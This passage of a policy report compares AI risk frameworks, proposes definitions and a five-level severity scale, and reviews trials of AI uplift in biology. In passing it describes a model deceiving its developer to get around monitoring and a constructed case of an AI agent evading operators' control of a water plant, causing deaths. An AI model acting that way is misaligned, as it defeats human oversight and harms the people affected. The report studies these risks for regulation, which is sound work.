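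"Equal" appears mostly in the EU column, but this is weaker evidence about the EU than it seems. The working definitions of manipulation and loss of control are close to the Code's own wording, so the Code was bound to match them. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their study, which built its categories partly from EU law and then found that the EU covered them best. A designer can check for this bias by rewriting the row definitions from another list, such as China's, and seeing which marks change.

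### Company frameworks

Company frameworks set out how a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The table should also have a column for each version of each company's framework. Laws already determine some of what these columns will contain. A company that signs the EU Code must assess the Code's four specified risks, which include manipulation. The Californian and New York laws require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but they do not mention manipulation. A company subject to all of these rules therefore has to address manipulation only because of the EU Code.

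Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code. An auditor should still compare the company's definitions with the Code's one by one, because "aligned" could mean that the categories are the same or only that they overlap.

### Two earlier comparisons

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the best-known attempt to merge such lists. Its researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies, line by line. They extracted every risk that a policy named explicitly, gave similar risks the same wording, and grouped them from the bottom up. The resulting taxonomy has four top-level categories (system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks), which are divided into 16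 groups, 45 headings and 314 detailed categories. The researchers didn't use language models at any stage because they worried that a model would invent categories.

In one of the researchers' examples, OpenAI's policy restricted tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited unlicensed practice of a profession. The researchers merged these rules into shared categories for legal, medical and financial advice. Google's policy also covered accounting and government services, which no other developer mentioned, so each became its own category.

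The comparison also revealed gaps. The researchers sorted the company policies into 13 sets and found that more than ten referred to attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, but only six explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. They made this count before AI agents were in wide use, and companies have since changed their policies, so it is better evidence of what the method can find than of what companies prohibit now.

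A more serious limitation for safety audits is that AIR 2024 omits the policies companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release, which are the ones an auditor of frontier models most needs to compare. It uses companies' rules for customers instead, because it was designed to compare legal prohibitions. Its list of 314 items is also too long for a common core, the short list that every country would use. Some items could never be included, such as "subverting state power", which comes from Chinese rules and which AIR 2024 says amounts to censorship.

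Two years later, Schwab and colleagues recorded what each legal provision required, of whom, and with what force, rather than merging lists into a new taxonomy. They covered 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, India, South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom, and found 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions. The study excluded the United States and China, as well as defense and national security in all jurisdictions.

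Among the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 21 addressed cyber risks, 21 fundamental rights, 15 threats to democracy or manipulation of society, 11 loss of control, and 11 CBRN weapons. A provision could count under several risks. Loss of control appeared in four quite different forms: in the United Arab Emirates, a ban on AI autonomously hurting or deceiving people; in New South Wales, limits on self-replication; in India, human approval for critical actions; and in the EU Code, a duty not to proceed. No two of these shared a threshold or trigger.

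Schwab and colleagues also measured how much the choice of list affects the result by comparing the same 127 legal prohibitions with two sets of proposed "red lines", meaning things AI should never do or be used for. One set came from a meeting called the Athens Roundtable and covered 54% of the prohibitions. The other came from a campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and covered 43%. The gap arose mainly because only the Athens set had a category for human rights and justice.

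The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced a mapping of more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies. A designer could use the mapping to find documents that mention a particular risk, then compare their wording by hand.

### Do the major powers agree on four risks?

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, claimed that major powers are converging on four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift (the extra help an AI system gives over other tools), large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that operators cannot reliably predict or control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), first published by Forbes, summarizes the argument.

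The claim holds up fairly well if it only means that governments worry about the same topics. The EU Code specifies nearly the same four risks. All four also appear in some form in the Chinese frameworks, if disinformation counts as manipulation. The Californian and New York laws cover all but manipulation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy.

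Some of the evidence in the article is weaker than it looks. It cites laws in Brazil and South Korea, but Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil's general AI bill had not passed and that South Korea's Act names none of the four risks. It also cites frameworks from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and from the Shanghai AI Lab, but these show what developers think, not necessarily what their governments would sign. The article calls these the risks "nobody disputes" but describes the fourth as the most debated and hardest to define.

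There is much less agreement on what to do. Among the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, one concerned CBRN weapons and none concerned offensive cyber capability. Their study did not cover the United States or China, so it cannot settle a claim about them, but it did cover several of the countries the article relies on. Fundamental rights are not on the think tank's list, although they appeared in as many risk assessment provisions as cyber did and in almost twice as many as CBRN, so frequency does not set the four listed risks apart either. The four are probably best understood as the risks that governments find easiest to discuss together. That is a good reason to start a common core with them, but it does not tell us how to define them.

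Of the three categories that need the most work, the list clearly includes biological misuse, partly covers autonomous escalation, and omits systemic bias. An AI system that extends its own actions fits the fourth risk, and the article mentions attacks on nuclear command systems under cyber escalation, but an AI system that escalates a conflict between states has no entry of its own.

### One phrase, several meanings

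A designer who borrows the phrase "systemic risk" without its definition leaves its meaning unclear, because different sources define it differently. Schwab and colleagues quote the Bank for International Settlements, which defines it in finance as a risk of disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Under the EU AI Act, it is a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In the *International AI Safety Report*, it refers to the effects of widespread deployment.

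Three constructed cases show how far apart these meanings are:

| Case | EU AI Act | Finance | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps a novice make a pathogen | Yes | No | No, this is misuse |
| Several large banks rely on one model, and an error stops their lending in the same week | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, though it is also a malfunction |
| Widespread use of AI gradually removes entry-level jobs | Possibly | No | Yes |

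No case clearly counts as a "systemic risk" under all three meanings of the term. If a bank regulator, an EU official and a safety researcher each reported "one systemic risk", the first could mean a lending freeze, the second a pathogen and the third a labor market disruption. In a crosswalk, any two of these meanings would be "overlapping" at best.

Schwab and colleagues counted a risk as systemic if it could plausibly cause either serious disruption of a sector or what the OECD calls a serious AI incident. That is reasonable, but it is a fourth meaning of the term, so their totals aren't comparable with a list of systemic risks under EU law. The meaning can also change within one country's rules for AI. Under South Korea's guidelines, banks and other financial companies should report AI incidents that might escalate into systemic risk, presumably in the financial sense.

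A shared taxonomy should therefore not use "systemic risk" as a category. If an auditor needs the term for legal reasons, the record can include it in a separate field with its source, such as "systemic risk (EU AI Act, Article 3(65))". The finding still goes under a heading that describes what the model can do.

### Which categories a common core needs

The crosswalk supports five categories that several lists already share in some form, and a sixth that they mostly leave out. As suggested earlier for audits before release, the definitions below are based on what a model can do or tends to do.

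| Category | Short definition |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse | The model can substantially help a person cause disease or death with a biological agent. |
| Other weapons of mass harm | The model can substantially help a person make or use a chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. |
| Cyber offence | The model can break into, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission, or can substantially help a person do so. |
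| Manipulation | The model can distort what people believe or do through deception, pressure or the exploitation of personal weaknesses. The target is either a large population or someone whose decisions affect many others. |
| Loss of control | The model tends to act in ways that stop people from reliably directing, correcting or shutting it down. |
| Military escalation | The model tends to raise the stakes in a conflict between states without a human decision. |

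Biological misuse has its own category, although most lists combine it with other weapons. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens takes different experts and methods from testing its knowledge of nuclear materials, which is enough to separate them under the Eticas splitting rule. A country that reports only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a group can still add the two categories together, but it couldn't separate a combined figure later.

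The definition of cyber offence covers both attacks that a person directs and attacks that the model carries out alone, because the EU Code emphasizes help for attackers and the American laws cover only unsupervised attacks. A separate field can record which kind of attack occurred. The phrase "without their owners' permission" excludes a security team that uses a model to test its own network, although the skills are much the same. If a model attacks a system against its instructions, the main heading should be loss of control, with the cyberattack recorded as the event. Otherwise the payroll fault from the first section would again fall under two headings.

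The definition of manipulation needs a limit because politicians, advertisers and health campaigns all try to change minds. The EU Code lists persuasion as a means of manipulation, which could be misread to cover a model that argues well and honestly. The core definition therefore depends on how the model influences people, not whether it succeeds. It also leaves out China's wider category of "information content risks", on which the Communist Party has an "unwavering focus", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Countries could agree to report large-scale deception without agreeing on which political opinions are acceptable.

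Military escalation is the only category for which designers will find almost no existing wording to borrow. Its absence from the lists is only weak evidence that governments think it unimportant, since the EU AI Act and South Korea's Act both exempt systems intended only for military use. Governments may cover it in documents they do not publish. A definition of autonomous escalation will have to cover both military escalation and a model that extends its own actions.

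Bias is harder to classify. It appears in some form in the EU, Chinese and South Korean columns, more than manipulation does, but the American laws omit it and no list treats it as a catastrophe in itself. Whether it belongs in the core depends on whether designers decide that many small harms can add up to a catastrophic one.

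## Deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic

The taxonomy's designers have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe before anyone can say whether small harms add up to one. They could set a threshold for casualties or damage, which is easy to apply but leaves out harms that nobody can count. They could use a qualitative test, such as whether a society can still cope, which covers more kinds of harm but leaves more room for disagreement. Or they could grade several kinds of harm on a scale. This would preserve the most information, but countries would have to agree on many thresholds instead of one.

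### Fixed numbers in California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to "the death of, or serious injury to ..." or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

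The law excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count falls in the value of shares as damage, so an AI system that caused a stock market crash would not meet the damage test through share prices alone.

The current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same test. Both states started with a higher number. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts New York's figure at 100 deaths in December 2025. The findings at the start of the California law do not explain the choice of 50.

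With fixed thresholds for deaths and damage, two auditors who agree on the facts will agree on the result. But an incident that killed 49 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall just below both thresholds. An auditor who examines a model before release must also rely on an estimate, and can rarely tell a risk of 40 deaths from a risk of 60.

California's 50-person threshold mainly determines which risks a company's safety framework must cover, and it matters less for reporting. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. California will review its definition of "frontier model" every year, but the law doesn't require a similar review for "catastrophic risk", so inflation will slowly lower the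 $1 billion threshold in real terms.

### Qualitative tests in the EU and the OECD

The EU AI Act's test for systemic risk depends on whether the impact on the EU market is significant and whether the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", with no threshold in deaths or dollars. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes that phrase from Article 3(65). Regulators can apply the test to harms that nobody could price, such as a loss of fundamental rights, but they can also disagree in good faith about what "significant" means.

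The Act does use a number to determine which models its systemic risk rules cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing power used in training. This threshold helps a regulator choose which models to audit, but it doesn't measure how bad a finding is.

The OECD has two terms for events more severe than an ordinary AI incident. Perset and Aranda define one of them, a serious AI incident, using more severe versions of the four harms in their basic definition. The event must lead to "the death of a person" or serious harm to health, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

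Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the normal life of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". They adapted this from the definitions that the UN's disaster office and the Red Cross use.

One death is enough for a serious incident under the OECD's definition, which is far below California's threshold. But read literally, the infrastructure criterion would exclude a three-week power cut that killed nobody, because engineers eventually restored the power. The OECD also defines a serious AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Most findings in a taxonomy of catastrophic risk would meet that definition, but so would a chatbot whose bad medical advice could plausibly kill one person. Auditors need more levels to distinguish these cases.

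### A graded scale in use: the MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate how bad AI risks could become, using a five-level scale. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

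The study covered the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how much harm they expected over five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario in which governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The scale describes ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

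| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
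| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information. These five risks also had the highest average severity. With pragmatic measures, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

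The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and said developers of general-purpose models, governments and standards bodies were most responsible for reducing the risks. They agreed less about priorities. When each expert chose up to three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

The website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* project states in one place that 18 of the risks "have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes". This wording makes an average of opinions sound like a measurement. Many of the experts specialize in AI risk, some volunteered through a public form, and 79% of those whose region is known live in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk specialists may be more worried than others, and that subject experts often give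 extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The percentages also do not add up to an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the experts were not asked about them jointly. A 10% estimate is not necessarily the chance of a million deaths, since an expert could have been thinking of a $100 billion loss in which nobody died. The 10% mark also does little to help a designer narrow down categories, because three quarters of the risks passed it.

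The study is more helpful on how to build a scale. In a pilot, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion, but the testers found this too low, and estimates already put annual damage from cybercrime above that. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion without raising the top of level 4, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. They preferred this to adding a sixth level because that would have made the experts' task harder. Auditors who must assign every case a level need each level to begin where the previous one ends.

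### What the thresholds imply about lives and money

California and the Delphi study both use the word "catastrophic", but their thresholds are far apart:

| | California and New York | Delphi study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 1 million killed | 20,000 times |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $100 billion | 100 times |
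| Damage divided by people | $20 million per casualty | $100,000 per death | 200 times |

The last row shows the exchange rate between money and casualties implied by each source's thresholds. If California's $1 billion in damage is as bad as its 50 casualties, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million. If the Delphi scale's $100 billion is as bad as its million deaths, each death is equivalent to $100,000. The comparison is rough because California counts serious injuries along with deaths, and neither source was meant to put a price on life. Still, the rate affects how cases rank. On the Delphi scale, a financial crash that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic, while an outbreak that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe" by its death toll.

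Every scale that sets both deaths and monetary damage for the same level implies an exchange rate between lives and money, so it is better to choose the rate first and derive the thresholds from it. Some designers will still object to any such rate.

### Combining several measures: the DORA rules

European financial regulators combine several measures of harm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when a bank, insurer or other financial company has had a "major incident" with its computer systems under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. The rules cover all such systems, not just AI. The main thresholds are:

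| What the company checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Duration | Over 24 hours in total, or over 2 hours of downtime for systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU countries |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Data | A loss that affects the company's business objectives or legal duties, or a malicious break-in that may cause data losses |

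An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds. A malicious break-in that may cause data losses is enough without a second threshold. The cost threshold is low because regulators want to hear about trouble early and stop it from spreading to other companies.

In a hypothetical example, a fault locks 50,000 of the 400,000 clients who use a bank's payment service out for three hours. The incident is major because 12.5% of clients is above the client threshold and three hours is above the two-hour threshold for duration. If the fault had affected 30,000 clients, or 7.5%, only the duration would have passed its threshold, and the incident would not have been major.

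DORA is only partly useful as a model for a severity scale, because it measures several kinds of harm but then classifies each incident as either "major" or not. A three-hour fault at one bank and a week without card payments across Europe are both "major". A taxonomy could use the same separate measures and add severity levels to them.

### Small countries

DORA's client threshold is 10% of a company's clients or 100,000 clients, whichever is reached first. Companies with fewer than a million clients reach the 10% share first, and larger ones reach the 100,000 limit first. The European Commission added the absolute number because a large company could otherwise harm many clients without reaching 10%.

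Countries vary widely in size. An accident that killed 100 people in a country of 90,000 would kill one person in 900, and the same share of a country of 300 million would be over 330,000 people. The OECD's disaster test reflects this difference because it depends on what the affected society can cope with. It measures how badly the harm damages a country's ability to recover, which answers the objection that a relative test values a life in a small country more than a life in a large one. If meeting either an absolute or a relative threshold is enough, deaths in large countries also count as much as they would under an absolute threshold alone.

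A relative test needs a minimum. Otherwise a bus crash that killed 13 people in a country of 12,000 could count as a catastrophe.

### Single events and accumulated harm

In another hypothetical case, an unsupervised AI agent steals $40,000 from each of 30,000 companies over ten months. The total of $1.2 billion is above California's threshold if the thefts count as a single incident, but each theft is far below it if they are counted separately. SB 53 does not define "single incident", and Gomez and colleagues point out that it has no rule for adding incidents together. The OECD's definitions refer to a "series of events" partly so that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one.

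DORA explicitly requires a company to treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. The length of the period matters because, if the thefts continued at a steady rate, any six months would include only $720 million of them, which is less than $1 billion, while a 12-month period would include them all.

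Adding up harm over even a long period does not help much with standing conditions, because they contain no separate incidents to count. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, but if it did harm some, there would be no obvious start date for an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which monitor fraud losses and act when these exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of harm.

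A threshold based on the change in the rate of harm would detect a sudden worsening, but it could miss harm that is severe and steady. Auditors could therefore use the yearly total of harm to set the severity level and the change in the rate to decide how urgently to report.

### Irreversibility and probability

If someone steals the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can't get every copy back. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft would score low on a scale of deaths and damage. California treats such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues instead assess irreversibility separately, asking whether people can contain the problem, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state.

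Recording irreversibility in a separate field is better than raising the severity level of every irreversible harm. Every death is irreversible, so that rule would move every fatal accident up the scale without giving auditors new information.

Probability also needs its own field, separate from severity. Suppose one finding has a 50% chance of leading to 200 deaths and another has a 1% chance of leading to 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, but 10,000 casualties at once could overwhelm a country's hospitals. The 1% is also likely to be a guess. If the true figure were 0.1% or 5%, the expected number would be 10 or 500. A single combined score would hide both the difference in scale and the uncertainty. DORA counts a cyber threat as significant only if it has a "high probability" of materializing, which is reasonable for banks but would remove most catastrophic risks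 from an audit.

Auditors usually score a hazard by its worst plausible outcome, but they can imagine a path from almost any fault to disaster. One way to limit this speculation is to require some evidence for each step of the path, such as a test result, a past case or an expert's written estimate. The auditor then scores the harm that would follow from the last step supported by evidence.

### A sample five-level scale

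The scale below is a constructed example. It uses California's implied rate of $20 million per casualty throughout.

| Level | People killed or seriously injured | Damage or financial loss | Essential services and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Up to $20 million | A local service stops for hours |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | Over $20 million, up to $100 million | A town loses a service for days |
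| 3 | 6 to 50 | Over $100 million, up to $1 billion | A region loses a service for weeks |
| 4 | 51 to 5,000 | Over $1 billion, up to $100 billion | A country loses a service for weeks, or must annul a national election |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 5,000 | Over $100 billion | Several countries lose services for months, or a national government can no longer function |

Auditors score an incident by its actual harm and a hazard by its worst plausible harm, and the column with the highest score determines the level. They add together the harm from all incidents with the same cause in any 12-month period. A level 4 case moves to level 5 if it kills or seriously injures more than 0.1% of a country's people or costs more than 10% of its annual output. Auditors record irreversibility and probability in separate fields.

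Several of the scale's thresholds match existing ones so that auditors can translate their scores. Level 2 begins at one death, as does the OECD's "serious incident" category. Level 4 begins at the California and New York thresholds, and level 5 at the Delphi study's financial threshold. Governments could then attach different duties to the same levels. For example, one country could require reporting from level 2 and another from level 4. Because level 5 covers everything from 6,000 deaths to human extinction, level 5 records should also include a rough estimate of deaths. The scale has no column for rights violations, but designers can add one if they decide that systemic bias belongs in the taxonomy.

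The three constructed cases below are the pathogen finding from the earlier sample record, the thefts, and an accident on an island. In the accident, an AI agent built on a frontier model runs a water plant and evades its operators' control for a day. As a result, 95 people die or fall seriously ill in a country of 90,000.

| | Help with a pathogen | Thefts from companies | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
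| Type of record | Hazard | Incident | Incident |
| Level from the table | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Final level | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Can people stop it and restore what was lost? | Probably not after a release | Mostly, if they recover the money | They regained control, but cannot undo the deaths |
| Meets the California and New York test? | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not already public | Only if the thefts are a single incident | Yes |
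| OECD term | Serious hazard | Serious incident, if the country considers the loss serious | Serious incident, possibly a disaster |
| Delphi level | 4 or 5, depending on whether over 1 million deaths are plausible | 4 | 3 |

The pathogen finding stays at level 5 even though the auditor had low confidence that a real novice could succeed, because that doubt belongs in the probability field. Without the 12-month rule, the thefts would appear in the statistics as 30,000 level 1 incidents.

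The water plant accident moves up a level because 95 people are just over 0.1% of the island's population. On the Delphi scale it would be two levels lower, in the same group as an accident that killed one person. In a country of 9 million, it would have stayed at level 4.

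## Defining biological misuse

The pathogen finding in the earlier sample record had the highest severity level, although the auditor doubted that a real novice could succeed with the model's help. A definition of biological misuse has to address that doubt. Textbooks and search engines also help people with biology, so the definition should cover only help that lets a person do something they couldn't do with those sources alone.

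### Advice and design tools

A general-purpose model could contribute to an attack by giving advice. It can summarize research papers, spot mistakes in a plan and answer follow-up questions, much as an experienced colleague would. The main worry is that people without training could attempt things they previously couldn't do.

Biological design tools are more specialized. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict how a molecule will behave or suggest a new one. Scientists use them to develop medicines. A novice would struggle to use the results, so the main worry is that experts might design something more dangerous than what already exists. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes an index of these tools compiled by two research organizations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND. The index covers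 each tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. Accessibility matters to an auditor because if anyone can download a tool, its developer cannot refuse a request or block a user.

Advice and design tools increasingly overlap. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, software that lets a model plan and operate other tools can make the system more capable than the model alone, and can provide help that the model alone would restrict. An auditor who tested a chatbot and a design tool separately could miss what they can do together. General-purpose models are also taking on specialized work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model can outperform specialized protein models at a prediction task.

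### Measuring uplift as a difference

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. Suppose a share p₀ of people succeed at a task with the other tools, called the baseline, and a share p₁ succeed when they also have the model. The absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀, and the relative uplift is p₁ ÷ p₀. These can rank the same groups in opposite orders, as in this constructed example:

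| | People with basic training | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with baseline tools | 10% | 50% |
| Success with the model | 15% | 70% |
| Absolute uplift | 5 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Relative uplift | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| People who try | 1,000 | 20 |
| Extra successes | 50 | 4 |

The model helps the experts four times as much in absolute terms, but it helps the people with basic training slightly more in relative terms. The people with basic training also account for most of the extra successes, because there are so many of them. Either group could still matter more, since one expert might do far more damage than one person with basic training. Auditors should report the success rates both with and without the model, because a reader can calculate either kind of uplift from them but cannot recover the rates from a ratio such as "1.5 times".

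The choice of measure can decide the result of an audit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, counts uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and is at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that is 10 percentage points. The experts in the example could pass this test, but the people with basic training would fail it, even though their success rate rose by half.

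Some sources use "uplift" without specifying a baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* defines "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Under that definition, a model could provide uplift even if it added nothing for someone who already had an equally good model.

### Four choices behind every uplift figure

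An uplift figure means little unless the auditor states whose ability the test measured, the baseline, the stage of work it covered, and what counted as success. These choices differ across laws and company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian law and the EU Code, has three tiers of CBRN risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

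| Text | Whose ability | Baseline | Stages | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Malicious actors of any skill | None named | Design through to use | "Significantly" lowers barriers or raises the potential impact |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Excludes information already public in similar form | Creation or release | "Expert-level assistance" |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of a known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
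| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert, or a system working without people | None named | Development of a new threat, or the full cycle of making a regulated or new one | Enables the expert, or completes the work |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None named | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The few specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit | Design through to deployment of a new weapon | Replaces the specialists |

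Gupta and colleagues also drew on the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They found that company frameworks largely share three requirements: the users are not experts, the model makes production and deployment reliable, and it gives expert-level instruction that produces material uplift. But each company still decides who counts as an expert and how much uplift is material.

Even "novice" has no settled meaning. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues required biology participants to have passed at least one college course in the life sciences, but excluded anyone with a degree in the field. A biology graduate would therefore count as a novice under Anthropic's threshold but be too qualified for Amazon's trial. This matters because, according to *Artificial intelligence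 and biosecurity*, people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Developers can probably use the choice of baseline to their advantage more easily than any other choice, even without meaning to. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a search engine, and three successive models raise this to 16%, 22% and 28%. If each developer compares its model with the one before, the uplift is always 6 percentage points, and no model crosses a 10-point threshold. But the third model's uplift over the search engine is 18 points.

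OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this drift, but it cannot show whether releasing a particular model makes any difference when people can already use a similar one. It is also hard to recreate, since search engines now include AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had to make sure their comparison group avoided Google's AI summaries. Auditors can use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model belongs in the category and a current baseline to show what releasing it would add.

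### What the trials found

Four recent trials illustrate how much depends on these choices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) watched novices work in a real laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer, and Gupta and colleagues had experts grade written plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing Beam, a new model, with Kimi K3, an existing one.

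| Trial | Participants | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices, in groups of 10 and 47 | Internet without AI | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training, across all four CBRN fields | Internet search | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |
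| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 | No statistically significant difference |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work with or without models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The core tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed them. The models often gave wrong details for the hardest planning task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

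With only nine successes, the trial could not measure uplift precisely. The ratio of success rates between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. AI therefore made no clear difference if only finished work counts, but it probably helped a little if partial progress counts too.

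Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift on computer-based tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These tasks required no manual skill, which is probably the main reason for the gap. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this does not show that the novices had become experts. Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the uplift could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stay the same.

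Gupta and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model had to improve both plans that people wrote from scratch and plans they had already written without it. In biology, the model improved neither kind enough to meet the test, although experts rated 19% of the plans written or revised with AI as expert-level or better. The finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out a smaller uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

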